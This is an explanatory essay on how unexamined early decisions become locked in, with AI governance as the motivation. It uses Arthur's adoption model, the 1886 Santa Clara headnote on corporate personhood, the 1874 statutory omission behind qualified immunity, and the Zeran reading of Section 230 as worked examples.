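# How early, unexamined decisions in AI governance become locked in, and how they can be reopened

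## What makes an early decision hard to change

AI governance is the set of laws, technical standards, company policies and measurement practices that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of it is only a few years old. The people who first developed it had to settle many questions quickly, such as what counts as an AI system, which models deserve extra scrutiny and what a developer has to test for. They debated some of these at length, but decided others by copying an older text or picking a plausible number.

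An *unexamined decision* is a choice people make without argument or evidence on the point that later matters. Some are dropped at the first revision, but others last for generations. One that lasted is the court reporter's summary of Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad, an 1886 US Supreme Court case, which lawyers came to cite to support the claim that corporations are persons.

Since the 1980s, economists and legal scholars have studied why a choice can outlive the reasons for it, using three terms that are easily confused. *Path dependence* means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present conditions. *Increasing returns* means that a choice becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. *Lock-in* means that a better alternative is available but the expense and effort of switching keep the old choice in place. If a country drives on the left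 because its first drivers happened to, that is path dependence, but it is lock-in only if driving on the right would be better.

### Arthur's model of adoption

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur built the model that much of the later debate starts from. Many goods face diminishing returns. In *Increasing Returns*, Arthur gives the example of hydroelectric power in Norway, where each new dam costs more once engineers have used up the good sites. A technology or a standard can instead become more valuable as more people adopt it, because engineers improve what people already use and users gain from sharing it.

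An early version of the article, Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), opens with an island where cars have just arrived and drivers have no preference between left and right. At first they drive on both sides. Then slightly more drivers end up on one side, perhaps because a dog ran into the road, and the rest join them for safety.

The model uses the order in which people arrive in place of the dog. Adopters come one at a time, and each must choose option A or option B and keep it. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B, in random order. For each option, an adopter adds how much they like it to begin with to a bonus for every earlier adopter of it, then chooses the option with the higher total. In an illustrative case, everyone values their preferred option at 10 and the other at 8, and each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to the option they chose.

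The first arrival simply takes their favourite, 10 against 8. Suppose that chance then sends a run of people who prefer A. To the next person who prefers B, option A is worth 8 plus 0.1 for each of its adopters, and B is worth 10 plus 0.1 for each of its own. A becomes the better choice once its lead, multiplied by 0.1, exceeds the 2 points of difference in taste. An online guide, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, gives the general condition, which in words is:

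lead needed > (value of preferred option − value of the other) ÷ gain per adopter

Here that is (10 − 8) ÷ 0.1, or 20.

| A's lead over B | A's advantage to someone who prefers A | A's advantage to someone who prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2 | −2 |
| 10 | +3 | −1 |
| 20 | +4 | 0 (a tie) |
| 21 | +4.1 | +0.1 |
| 100 | +12 | +8 |

When A leads by exactly 20, people who prefer B are indifferent between the two. Once A leads by 21, everyone chooses A, so its lead can only grow. The same happens for B if it gets 21 ahead. Since the two options start level, each wins half the time, and with these numbers it takes about 400 arrivals on average for one to win. For most of that period, a chance run of people who prefer the trailing option can still put it ahead.

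Arthur concluded that a small subsidy can tip the contest while it is open but does nothing once one option is well ahead. In the example, when A leads by 21, a bonus of slightly more than 0.1 would win back people who prefer B. When A leads by 100, the bonus has to exceed 8, which is most of what B was worth to them at the start.

In the symmetrical example, A and B are equally good overall. To show a real loss, Arthur used different payoffs, which the economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) reprint in *Path Dependence* in order to criticize them. Option A pays its first adopter 10, and the payoff rises by 1 for every ten adoptions. Option B pays its first adopter 4, but the payoff rises by 3 for every ten. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second person, and everyone after that chooses A too. Yet B would have paid as much as A at 30 adoptions, and at 100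 it would have paid 34 compared with A's 20.

Liebowitz and Margolis reply that real adopters have more foresight than this. If people can foresee a hundred adopters, they can all see that they should pick B. If someone owns B, say through a patent, the owner can pay early adopters to join and recover the money from later ones. The trap also arises only if the option that starts out worse gains faster from adoption, and rival standards often gain at much the same rate. These are strong objections for products, and the two economists have used them, along with historical evidence, to challenge the most famous supposed case of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard.

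These arguments carry less force for rules. Nobody owns a statutory definition, so nobody profits from getting others to adopt a better one. Liebowitz and Margolis concede much of this, saying they are "less sanguine that problems of path dependence are reliably avoided" where law grows out of earlier law. But they also cite a counterexample. Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein studied US state statutes for limited liability companies and found a strong drift towards uniform wording. The first version of a provision was not especially likely to become the standard one, so being first is evidently not enough, even where legislators want to match each other.

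Arthur's model also differs from lawmaking in that its adopters can never change their minds, whereas a legislature can amend a statute whenever it has the votes.

### When path dependence shows a mistake

Showing that a rule depends on its past proves little, because almost everything durable has a history. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis sorted claims of path dependence into three degrees and illustrated them with the contest between two home video formats, VHS and Beta.

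In *first-degree path dependence*, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. If VHS and Beta were equally good, for example, VHS's chance win left nobody worse off.

In *second-degree path dependence*, people end up with an outcome they regret but could not have foreseen. Suppose Beta later proved to be the better format, for reasons no buyer could have known when VHS took over. The choice of VHS would have been wrong in hindsight but reasonable given what people knew at the time.

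*Third-degree path dependence* involves an error that somebody could have avoided at the time, or could still fix now for a net gain. Perhaps most buyers preferred Beta but didn't know that others did too, so a slim early lead for VHS grew into dominance. Or perhaps everyone would gain from a switch today, but each person is waiting for others to switch first.

Only this last kind shows a mistake, because a harmless accident leaves no one worse off and people cannot fairly be blamed for an outcome they could not foresee. Showing that an error was avoidable requires naming a better option and showing that someone had the relevant information, or could have got it, and had a workable way to act on it. Liebowitz and Margolis apply this test strictly. If the only way to discover the better format was to survey every possible buyer, at a cost greater than the gain, they would say no better option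 was ever available. They also use "lock-in" only for cases where switching would be cheap, which is narrower than the sense given above. They think the popular story about the videotapes is false. In their account, Beta had a head start of about two years, and VHS overtook it because its larger cassette held longer recordings.

Drafters of early AI rules have limited time, so leaving a minor point unexamined can be sensible. Criticizing them for it is justified when a quick check would have exposed the problem, such as reading a source the text cites or asking what a threshold would cover in two years.

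### How law holds on to earlier choices

Under *stare decisis*, the practice by which courts follow earlier decisions, each ruling gives later courts a reason to decide the same way. *Path Dependence in the Law* (2001), by the legal scholar Oona Hathaway, distinguishes three kinds of path dependence in such a system, each borrowed from a different field.

The increasing-returns strand of path dependence comes from economics. Each decision makes it more likely that the next will take a particular form, much as each person who adopts a technology makes it more attractive to the next person. The pattern can also appear outside the courts. *Privacy Enforcement and Path Dependence* traces it at the US Federal Trade Commission, which has developed American privacy policy largely through individual enforcement cases. Each case has to build on earlier ones, so the agency loses options that a regulator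 writing rules from scratch would still have. Even a new remedy such as algorithmic disgorgement, an order to destroy software that a company built from improperly obtained data, can preserve the old theory of harm.

In the evolutionary strand, which comes from biology, law stays stable for long periods and then changes in bursts. Even during a burst, judges work with inherited doctrines, and they adapt an old category to a new object more readily than they invent a new category.

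Sequencing, the strand that comes from rational choice theory, concerns the order in which questions come up. For example, three judges might rank three possible rules differently from best to worst. The first ranks them X, Y, Z; the second Y, Z, X; the third Z, X, Y. By two votes to one, the court prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. If the first case pits X against Y, the court chooses X and replaces it with Z in a later case. If the first case pits Y against Z, the court chooses Y and later replaces it with X. The judges and their opinions are the same in both histories, so the outcomes differ only because of the order of the cases, which no judge chose.

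*The Path Dependence of the Law* points out that a judge who sees nothing new in a case has little need to justify the rule, so precedent arguably also discourages judges from noticing that conditions have changed. For unexamined decisions, this effect may matter more than the others, because a rule that nobody argued for at the start can continue for years without anyone having to justify it.

*The Evolution of Common Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2006) offers a more hopeful view. It models judges who must respect an earlier rule but may *distinguish* a new case from it by adding a fact the earlier court did not consider. In its example, the first dog-bite case depends on how aggressive the dog was, so the judge makes aggressiveness the only test of liability. A later judge hears a case about a gentle retriever whose owner let it off the leash in a playground, and adds location to the rule.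 In the model, this process improves the law on average, even when judges have strong biases, because the biases tend to cancel out while the added facts remain.

Distinguishing a precedent takes effort, however, and Gennaioli and Shleifer assume that only judges who disagree strongly enough with a rule will do it. A mistake nobody has noticed is therefore unlikely to be corrected this way.

Hathaway concluded that courts should consider loosening stare decisis where path dependence is likely to be especially harmful. Sourgens (2016), in *The Virtue of Path Dependence in the Law*, accepts much of this diagnosis, including the danger that the accidents of litigation will entrench policies nobody fully considered. But he defends building law case by case, arguing that it stays open to new facts and improves slowly, by steps that last. They disagree partly about speed. Slow correction is tolerable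 where conditions change over decades, but much less so where the technology changes within a year.

How hard a rule is to correct also depends on what else rests on it. In *Path Dependence and Legal Development*, the legal scholar John Bell (2013) calls this *embeddedness*, meaning how many other parts of the law depend on a given approach, especially where the structure or organization of the legal system supports it. Suppose a statute defines a term and uses it in a single reporting duty. Legislators can correct the definition easily. Now suppose that forty other provisions refer to the same definition, an agency has organized its staff around it, and companies have written it into their contracts. Anyone who wants to correct it must now work through the consequences for all of them. Bell's measure differs from Arthur's, which was the number of people who had made the same choice. A rule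 with only one adopter can still be very hard to remove if enough depends on it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* explains why it is difficult to choose carefully before early choices harden. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but know too little about its effects to say what they should change. By the time the effects are plain, the technology is part of the economy, and change "has become expensive, difficult and time-consuming" (quoted in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018). Collingridge's example was the car, whose design was still easy to alter in 1908, when nobody could have predicted the air pollution.

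*Social Control of Technological Risks* compares the dilemma with some forty years of experience and finds the tension real but far from crippling. Regulators have done well where a new technology causes harm in a familiar way, as when a new kind of factory emits known pollutants. They began to clean up cars only after millions of dirty ones were on the road, but they did catch up. They have also done well with civil aviation and nuclear power, where a few expert organizations run the systems and engineers can build in several layers of protection. The harder cases include harms that work through a newly discovered mechanism, harms that depend on how people respond to an invention, and technologies whose capabilities are diffuse and poorly defined. General-purpose AI fits that last description well.

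The dilemma also makes many early mistakes excusable. An early rule that fails because nobody could have known better belongs with the regrettable but reasonable choices in Liebowitz and Margolis's scheme. Unexamined decisions are a separate problem, because sometimes the information was available and nobody looked.

### Five questions for any early rule

These ideas lead to five questions that one can ask of a court ruling, a statutory definition, a technical standard or a benchmark.

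1. **Who decided?** Formal authority and actual influence can sit in different places. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The senators ran them, but the 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and Leach found that they shaped which kinds of regulation looked feasible at all.

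2. **How far did anyone examine the point?** Long debate over a law as a whole is no evidence that anyone discussed the particular number or phrase that later mattered. It also has to be clear what people could have found out at the time, or the criticism is only hindsight.

3. **What made the choice spread?** Later adopters may have gained from matching earlier ones, courts may have been following precedent, or drafters may have copied the nearest available text. A choice that spreads because it works well needs no special explanation.

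4. **What would switching cost?** This depends on how many other rules, contracts and habits rest on the choice, and on who would have to pay for the change.

5. **Has anyone switched?** A successful change shows that the cost was bearable, at least for the people who made it. The absence of change is harder to read, since a rule may survive because it is locked in or because it is good enough.

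## The 1886 headnote on corporations as persons

In January 1886 the US Supreme Court heard four days of argument about unpaid railroad taxes in California. The official report of the case, *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad Company*, is famous for the first line of its headnote, the reporter's summary printed above the Court's opinion. According to that line, corporations are persons under the Fourteenth Amendment. The amendment, ratified in 1868, forbids states to deny any person "the equal protection of the laws". Congress wrote it chiefly to protect formerly enslaved people.

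### A tax case decided on fences

California's 1879 constitution let most taxpayers subtract a mortgage from the taxable value of their property, but excluded railroads that ran through more than one county. The Southern Pacific owed more than $30 million on its mortgage, so the exclusion greatly increased its taxes. The railroad refused to pay, and Santa Clara County sued for $13,366.53 in tax for 1882. The railroad argued, among other things, that the mortgage rule denied it equal protection.

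That defence raises two separate questions, and much of the later confusion comes from conflating them. The first is whether the equal protection clause protects corporations at all. The second is whether this particular tax was unequal in a way the clause forbids. A court could hold that the clause protects corporations and still uphold the tax.

The railroads had already raised the question in a test case from San Mateo County. Their lawyer, the former senator Roscoe Conkling, told the justices in 1882 that the amendment's drafters had changed "citizens" to "persons" to include corporations. Conkling had served on the drafting committee and produced its unpublished journal as proof. Historians later found that the journal recorded no such change, as the legal scholar Adam Winkler recounts in *‘Corporations Are People’ Is Built on an Incredible 19th-Century Lie* (2018). The Court held the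 case for three years without deciding it, and then the parties settled. The railroad's lawyers left Conkling's story out when they argued Santa Clara.

A federal circuit court had ruled for the railroad on equal protection. One of its judges was Stephen Field, a Supreme Court justice who also sat on circuit and was a friend of the railroad's owner, Leland Stanford. The Supreme Court upheld the judgment on much narrower grounds. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote for the Court that the state tax board could assess only a railroad's franchise, roadway, roadbed, rails and rolling stock, but had also counted the fences along the line, at $300 a mile. Under California law fences were "improvements", which county officials had to assess. Harlan held that the fences could not be separated from the rest of the assessment, so all of it was void. The Court therefore did not need to consider what he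 called "the grave questions of constitutional law" in the case.

The lawyer Malcolm Harkins, in *The Uneasy Relationship of Hobby Lobby, Conestoga Wood, the Affordable Care Act* (2014), calls this an excuse. The county had pointed out in its brief that anyone could subtract $300 a mile from the total. Harlan answered that the record did not show which miles had fences, or whether they stood on one side of the track or both. Whoever is right about the arithmetic, the Court chose to avoid the constitutional issue and said it was doing so.

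### The remark, the letters and the headnote

Before the argument began, Chief Justice Morrison Waite told the lawyers that the Court did not wish to hear them on whether the equal protection clause applied to these corporations. "We are all of opinion that it does," he added, according to the Court's reporter.

The reporter was J. C. Bancroft Davis, a lawyer and former president of a small New York railway. On 26 May 1886, sixteen days after the decision, Davis sent Waite a memorandum of the remark and asked whether it was correct. Waite replied on 31 May that Davis had recorded what was said "with sufficient accuracy". He left Davis to decide whether the remark needed to be in the report, "inasmuch as we avoided meeting the constitutional question in the decisions".

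Davis put the remark just before the opinion and presented it as a direct quotation, although his letter had only summarized it. He also wrote a headnote that begins with "The defendant Corporations are persons within the intent of the clause" on equal protection and lists the point about the fences second. His letter had given Waite no hint that he planned such a headnote.

Harkins concludes that Davis meant to mislead. But he also documents that Davis's headnotes were often careless and that several justices complained about them, so carelessness is a plausible explanation too. Davis did little to hide the problem. On the page after the headnote begins, his statement of the case records that the Court "passed by" the constitutional questions, and anyone who read three pages past the headnote's first line could have seen that it did not match the opinion. Two years later, the summary above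 the *California Railroad Tax Cases* described the same issues as argued "(and not decided)" in *Santa Clara*.

### How the citation spread

The official volume came out no earlier than mid-November 1886, but judges soon treated the point as decided. Harlan, who had written the opinion that avoided the question, relied on Waite's remark in a dissent later that year. Justice Joseph Bradley, sitting as a circuit judge in 1887, wrote that the Court had "expressly held" that corporations were entitled to equal protection.

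Field did the most to put the point into the Court's own opinions. In *Pembina Consolidated Silver Mining and Milling Company v. Pennsylvania*, decided in March 1888, a Colorado company objected to a licence fee that Pennsylvania charged corporations from other states. Field wrote for the Court that "there is no doubt that a private corporation is included" in the word "person". He did not cite *Santa Clara*. The company lost because a state could set its own terms for outside corporations, so Field's sentence was a *dictum*, a remark that did not affect the result.

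A month later, in *Missouri Pacific Railway v. Mackey*, Field cited *Santa Clara* by its first page, 394, where the headnote begins. In *Minneapolis and St. Louis Railway v. Beckwith* (1889) he went further, writing that "it was so held" in *Santa Clara* that corporations are persons. He cited page 394 again, along with page 396, which has Waite's remark. Both pages come before the Court's opinion, which begins on page 397.

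| Year | Case | Author | Cited for corporate personhood | Did the corporation win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1888 | Pembina | Field | An 1830 remark on the purpose of corporations | No |
| 1888 | Mackey | Field | Santa Clara, Pembina | No |
| 1889 | Beckwith | Field | Santa Clara, Pembina | No |
| 1890 | Home Insurance v. New York | Field | Pembina | No |
| 1892 | Charlotte, Columbia and Augusta Railroad v. Gibbes | Field | Santa Clara, Pembina, Beckwith | No |
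| 1896 | Covington and Lexington Turnpike v. Sandford | Harlan | Santa Clara, Pembina, Beckwith, Gibbes | Yes |
| 1898 | Smyth v. Ames | Harlan | Santa Clara, Gibbes, an 1897 case | Yes |

Harkins counts seven opinions between 1888 and 1892 in which Field described corporations as persons or something close to it. The corporation lost every time, and Harkins thinks this helped the description escape scrutiny, because it didn't change the outcome. The Court's working habits also made scrutiny less likely. The justices usually heard a draft read aloud, sometimes only in part, and saw the written text after its author had delivered it in court. Waite, who was best placed to correct the record, had discouraged public dissent, and he died four days after Pembina.

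Corporations began to win in 1896. By then Harlan could write that the point was "now settled" and cite four cases for it. Three contained dicta by Field, and the fourth was Santa Clara. Each citation had given the next judge one more case to cite, which is the increasing-returns pattern Hathaway described.

In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on corporate spending in referendum campaigns. Justice Lewis Powell cited *Santa Clara* for the rule, by then almost a century old, that corporations are persons. Justice William Rehnquist dissented, but he cited *Santa Clara* for the same rule.

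The best-known attempt to reopen the question is Justice Hugo Black's dissent in *Connecticut General Life Insurance Company v. Johnson* (1938). Black argued that Americans had ratified the amendment to protect "weak and helpless human beings", and that nobody had told them it would free corporations from state control. He wanted the Court to overrule the cases that had extended the amendment to corporations. Yet he also wrote that in *Santa Clara* the Court had "decided for the first time" that the word "person" could include corporations. Black, the rule's leading opponent, thus accepted the headnote's account and gave up the argument that the Court had not decided the question in that case. Waite's letters to Davis were still unknown in 1938, but Black could have checked the headnote against Harlan's opinion, which had been available in law libraries for half a century.

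### Why the Court's 1906 warning changed nothing

In *United States v. Detroit Timber and Lumber Company* (1906), the Court rejected a party's reliance on a headnote. Justice David Brewer wrote that a headnote is "not the work of the court, nor does it state its decision". This headnote, also written by Davis, had misstated the case it summarized. The Court now puts a version of Brewer's warning at the top of its published decisions.

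By the same reasoning, the first line of the Santa Clara headnote has no legal authority. But Detroit Timber concerned a different case, and its parties had no reason to bring up corporate personhood. More importantly, the rule no longer depended on the headnote. The justices had been stating it in their own opinions since 1888 and relying on it to decide cases in corporations' favour since 1896. A lawyer who persuaded the Court to disregard Santa Clara would still have had to deal with Covington and Smyth.

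In *Smyth*, Harlan also cited *Gulf, Colorado and Santa Fe Railway v. Ellis*, an 1897 case that called it "well settled" that corporations are persons under the Fourteenth Amendment. Brewer, Field's nephew, wrote that opinion. He later warned lawyers against trusting headnotes, but by stating the point in an opinion he had helped make this headnote unnecessary.

### Would the outcome have been different without it?

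There is a good deal of evidence that the law would have developed the same way if Davis had left the sentence on corporate personhood out of his headnote. In the popular version of the story, corporations owe their constitutional rights to a clerical error or a trick. Winkler's article fairly calls Davis's summary "wildly inaccurate" and says that Field knew very well the Court had held no such thing, but neither point shows that the sentence changed how the law developed.

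Waite said all the justices agreed that the Fourteenth Amendment covered corporations, and he confirmed the substance of the remark in writing. The county's own lawyer, Delphin Delmas, agreed too. "Of course, corporations are persons," he told the Court, adding that he presumed no one had ever questioned it. But he disputed how much protection they got, arguing that a state may tax corporations differently because it creates them and gives them powers that individuals lack. Lawyers of the time were used to reading "person" broadly. In the 1820s the Supreme Court had read it to include corporations when interpreting a peace treaty and a criminal statute.

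The legal historian Evelyn Atkinson, in *Frankenstein's Baby* (2022), shows that the argument that the Fourteenth Amendment covered corporations was also well developed before 1886. A small group of corporate lawyers in California brought equal protection cases for Chinese immigrants and for railroads before the same sympathetic circuit judges. They presented shareholders as a persecuted group, comparable to a racial minority. In an 1882 railroad tax case, the circuit court declared that the amendment protected both the "despised laborer from China" and the "envied master of millions." The same lawyers brought *Santa Clara* and *Yick Wo v. Hopkins*, a founding case of modern civil rights law, which the Supreme Court decided on the same day.

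In Pembina, Field reached the headnote's conclusion without citing Santa Clara. Together with the earlier evidence, this suggests that Davis supplied a convenient citation for a result the justices would probably have reached anyway.

Harkins accepts that there may have been "a certain inevitability" about the Fourteenth Amendment's coverage of corporations, but he argues from what the justices did, because what they would have decided is speculation. He notes that in October 1886, lawyers in the first hearing of Home Insurance were still disputing whether Field's circuit court opinions were correct, and that the Court then split four to four without giving reasons. In April 1888, Bradley wrote for a unanimous Court that it was unnecessary to decide the Fourteenth Amendment question in a new set of California tax cases. To Harkins, this makes no sense if Santa Clara had settled the matter.

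Whether the clause protected corporations was a separate question from whether the tax was valid. Bradley could believe that the clause protected corporations, as he had written in 1887, and still be glad to avoid deciding whether California's mortgage rule violated it. When Waite wrote that the Court had avoided the "constitutional question," he may also have meant the one about the tax. Field wrote an angry concurrence on the day of the decision, complaining that his colleagues had ducked the important constitutional questions. Harkins and Winkler both treat that complaint as proof that Field later lied, but he may have mainly wanted the Court to confirm his circuit court's ruling that the tax was discriminatory.

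Even so, the headnote does not report a holding, because an opinion that judges share before anyone has argued the point is not one. Field's "so held" was wrong on any reading.

Harkins is more convincing when he complains about the missing reasons. Because the Court never wrote an opinion on coverage, it never had to explain why corporations count as persons or which rights follow. The justices disagreed about that. In *Spring Valley Water Works v. Schottler* (1884), Waite held that a corporation's powers depend entirely on the state law that created it. Field, dissenting alone, focused on the shareholders, who he thought kept all their constitutional protections. To write a reasoned opinion in 1886, the Court would have had to address that disagreement.

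In 2013 two federal appeals courts considered whether a business corporation could refuse, on religious grounds, to pay for its employees' contraceptives. They reached opposite results, and the eleven judges wrote eight opinions. Harkins attributes the disagreement to the lack of any settled account of what a corporate person is. For the same reason, judges have little guidance if someone claims rights for another kind of entity, such as an AI system.

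Winkler's *We the Corporations* (2018) makes the headnote look even less important, because it gives personhood only a "secondary role" in the growth of corporate rights. Courts that treated a corporation as a separate legal person have tended to give it fewer rights than its members had. In 1839, for example, the Supreme Court refused corporations the privileges of state citizenship for that reason. Rights grew faster when judges treated a corporation as an association and let it assert its members' rights, as the Court did in its first corporate rights case in 1809 and again in *Citizens United* (2010), on election spending.

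*The Long History of Corporate Rights* (Winkler, 2018) also reports that the Supreme Court heard 312 cases on the rights of corporations and 28 on the rights of African Americans between 1868 and 1912. These figures show who was using the Fourteenth Amendment, but they cover cases heard rather than cases won, so they cannot show how much the headnote contributed.

It is also unclear whether the rule is locked in, since critics disagree about what would be better. Some campaigners want a constitutional amendment saying that corporations have no constitutional rights. Winkler objects that governments could then seize a company's property without compensation, or censor a newspaper because a company owns it. Harkins finds no principled account of which rights corporations hold, but the Court could supply one without abandoning coverage. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, coverage may be a harmless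 result of an odd history, while the lack of reasons is closer to an avoidable error, since the justices had full briefs on the question in 1886 and could have written an opinion on it.

### Testing whether summaries steer judges

No one can test what would have happened after 1886 without Davis's headnote, but *Trial by Internet* (Thompson et al., 2022) describes an experiment in Ireland that tested whether summaries influence judges in general. Few Irish Supreme Court decisions had Wikipedia articles at the time, so law students wrote articles on more than 150 of them. The researchers put a randomly chosen half online and held back the rest. Since chance alone decided which cases got a public article, any consistent difference in later citations could be attributed to Wikipedia.

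A public article about a case increased judges' citations of it by more than 20 percent. The increase came mainly from the High Court, which hears many cases for the first time, and was mostly absent in the two appeal courts above it. It was strongest when the cited case supported the judge's argument. The articles also influenced the wording of judgments.

This fits the more cautious reading of Santa Clara, in which a handy summary gives judges an authority for something they already want to say. The experiment shows that judges pick up material from summaries that no court has checked. It measured citations and wording, so it cannot show that anyone won or lost a case because of a Wikipedia article. The students were trying to be accurate, but a mistake in an article could presumably have spread the same way.

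### Words dropped from a civil rights law in 1874

A copying error could do more harm where the people in charge had not already agreed on the result. The Civil Rights Act of 1871 lets people sue state officials who violate their constitutional rights. The version Congress passed made officials liable despite any state law, "custom, or usage of the State to the contrary notwithstanding". The official who compiled federal statutes into a single code, the Revised Statutes of 1874, left out this sixteen-word clause without explanation.

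In *Qualified Immunity's Flawed Foundation* (2023), the legal scholar Alexander Reinert drew attention to the omission. The doctrine of qualified immunity shields officials from many of these lawsuits. The Supreme Court began to develop it in 1967, assuming that Congress had meant to keep the defences officials already had under judge-made law. Reinert argues that Congress meant the opposite, because the missing clause expressly set aside state-law defences.

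One objection is that Congress enacted the Revised Statutes as law, so the shorter text is in force. Reinert's argument concerns what Congress intended in 1871, so this objection answers it less well than it would answer a claim about the current wording. Another objection is that the clause may refer only to state laws that authorized the abuse, not to defences against a lawsuit.

As in Santa Clara, lawyers relied on a convenient official text while the original that contradicted it was available all along. But Davis's addition matched what the justices apparently thought, whereas the 1874 omission, if Reinert is right, helped the Court reach a result that Congress had ruled out. In 2023 Don Willett, a federal appeals judge, discussed Reinert's finding in a concurring opinion, but added that a lower court could do nothing about it because only the Supreme Court can revise its own precedents.

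## First court rulings on internet platforms and on AI output

In 1997 a US appeals court decided how far Section 230, a law less than two years old, protects internet companies from lawsuits over what their users post. Unlike the justices in *Santa Clara*, these judges heard argument on the point and gave reasons. Other courts followed their ruling for more than two decades. The first rulings on AI output are far more tentative, although some published summaries already make them sound firm.

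### The choice in Zeran v. America Online

American libel law distinguishes publishers from distributors. A publisher, such as a newspaper, can be liable for a libel even if nobody can prove that it knew the statement was there. A distributor, such as a bookshop, is liable only if it knew or had reason to know about the libel.

In the 1990s, courts had to decide whether an online service was more like a publisher or a distributor. In 1991 a federal court treated CompuServe, which did not review its users' posts, as a distributor. In 1995 a New York trial court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it screened its message boards, so Prodigy was worse off for having screened them. Section 230, which became law nine months later, says that no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides, but it does not mention distributors.

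Kenneth Zeran's lawsuit depended on that omission. In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, an anonymous user of America Online (AOL) advertised T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack and listed Zeran's phone number. Zeran, who ran a business from his home in Seattle, was soon getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He complained to AOL repeatedly, but new posts kept appearing. He argued that AOL was liable as a distributor because it knew about the posts, and that Congress had abolished only publisher liability.

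The Fourth Circuit, a regional federal appeals court, ruled against Zeran six weeks after the hearing. Chief Judge Wilkinson (1997), in *Zeran v. America Online*, wrote that distributor liability is "merely a subset, or a species, of publisher liability". He reasoned that libel requires publication, so a distributor liable for libel must be a kind of publisher.

Wilkinson also gave practical reasons. A service would have to investigate every complaint and quickly decide whether the post was libellous. Since it could be liable for leaving a post up but not for taking one down, it would tend to delete whatever people complained about. A service that checked its own boards would also learn of more libels and so be liable for more, the problem Congress had set out to fix.

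Lawyers disputed this reading from the start. Within four months, the *Journal of Internet Law* published a critique, *Zeran v. AOL* (1998), subtitled "Why the Fourth Circuit is Wrong". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 1998, according to the Free Speech Center's article *Zeran v. America Online, Inc.*

Copyright law offers a partial test of Wilkinson's predictions, because since 1998 Congress has required websites to remove infringing material when notified of it, or lose their immunity. Large platforms have coped with the kind of burden he called "impossible". But people abuse copyright notices to take down lawful material, much as he feared.

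### How the reading spread

A ruling by one regional appeals court does not bind the others, so each could have interpreted the statute independently. Most followed *Zeran* or reached similar results. The table draws on a footnote by Judge Shwartz (2024) in *Anderson v. TikTok*, which departed from those rulings.

| Year | Circuit | Case | What the court protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Third | Green v. America Online | Failing to stop users from sending harmful messages |
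| 2008 | Fifth | Doe v. MySpace | Traditional editorial functions |
| 2010 | Eighth | Johnson v. Arden | The same functions as in Zeran, which it adopted |
| 2014 | D.C. | Klayman v. Zuckerberg | Deciding whether to print or retract content |
| 2014 | Sixth | Jones v. Dirty World | Traditional editorial functions, adopting Zeran |
| 2016 | First | Doe v. Backpage | A site's structure and operation, even where they helped sex traffickers |
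| 2019 | Second | Force v. Facebook | Using algorithms to arrange and display users' posts |
| 2019 | Ninth | Dyroff v. Ultimate Software | Recommendations and notifications |

Courts also extended the protection to practices that were not at issue in Zeran's 1997 case. Zeran had complained that AOL left messages up, but by 2019 courts were protecting platforms that used software to choose which posts each user saw.

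Judge Paul Matey, a critic of the rule, wrote in a separate opinion in *Anderson* that courts had "cut-and-paste copied" *Zeran*. Courts did not always adopt it without examining it, however. In *Doe v. AOL*, the plaintiff raised distributor liability again, and a justice of the Florida Supreme Court dissented on the point in 2001. Still, disagreeing with *Zeran* took more work than citing it, because a judge had to explain why a growing list of courts was wrong.

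### Justice Thomas's objection and the Third Circuit's departure

In October 2020 the Supreme Court declined to hear *Malwarebytes v. Enigma*, a dispute about filtering software. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed but added a statement on Section 230, which The Volokh Conspiracy excerpted in *Justice Thomas Writes in Favor of a Narrow Reading*. He objected that lower courts had discarded a well-known distinction between publishers and distributors, although Congress used only the word "publisher". Another part of the same 1996 act punished companies for knowingly displaying obscene material to children, even if someone else had created it, and Thomas found it odd that Congress would use Section 230 to silently abolish liability for knowing distribution. He also thought courts were wrong to protect companies from claims about their own conduct, such as careless product design.

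Thomas's statement has no legal force, and none of the parties had argued the point. In *Justice Thomas Writes a Misguided Anti-Section 230 Statement*, the law professor Eric Goldman pointed to Thomas's admission that he wrote "without the benefit of briefing".

The Court had a chance to interpret Section 230 in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023). Islamic State gunmen had killed Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student, in Paris in 2015, and her family sued Google because YouTube had recommended the group's videos. The justices heard argument on whether Section 230 covers recommendations. But in a companion case they ruled that similar plaintiffs had no valid claim under the anti-terrorism law. The Gonzalez family would therefore probably lose anyway, so the Court sent the case back without interpreting Section 230. That left open whether the statute protects recommendations, and *Zeran*'s treatment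 of distributors stayed unreviewed. When the Court turned down another case, *Doe v. Snap, Inc.*, in 2024, Thomas repeated his objection in dissent.

By waiting, the justices in *Gonzalez* avoided making passing remarks, like Field's on corporate personhood, that later judges might treat as law.

The Third Circuit decided *Anderson* in August 2024. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after attempting the "Blackout Challenge", in which people film themselves choking until they pass out. TikTok's algorithm had put a video of the challenge on her "For You" page. Her mother sued, and a trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230.

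The appeals court revived the lawsuit on new grounds. A few weeks earlier, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court had said that a platform engages in its own expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts. Judge Shwartz concluded that TikTok's recommendations were therefore TikTok's own speech and that Section 230 did not cover them, because it protects a company only from claims over someone else's speech.

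This left *Zeran*'s central choice unchanged. Shwartz wrote in a footnote that the court did not need to decide whether "publisher" includes distributors. Only Matey, in a separate opinion, said that *Zeran* had got this wrong. The majority distinguished the court's own 2003 decision in *Green* because that case involved no recommendation algorithm, a clear example of the distinguishing that Gennaioli and Shleifer modelled.

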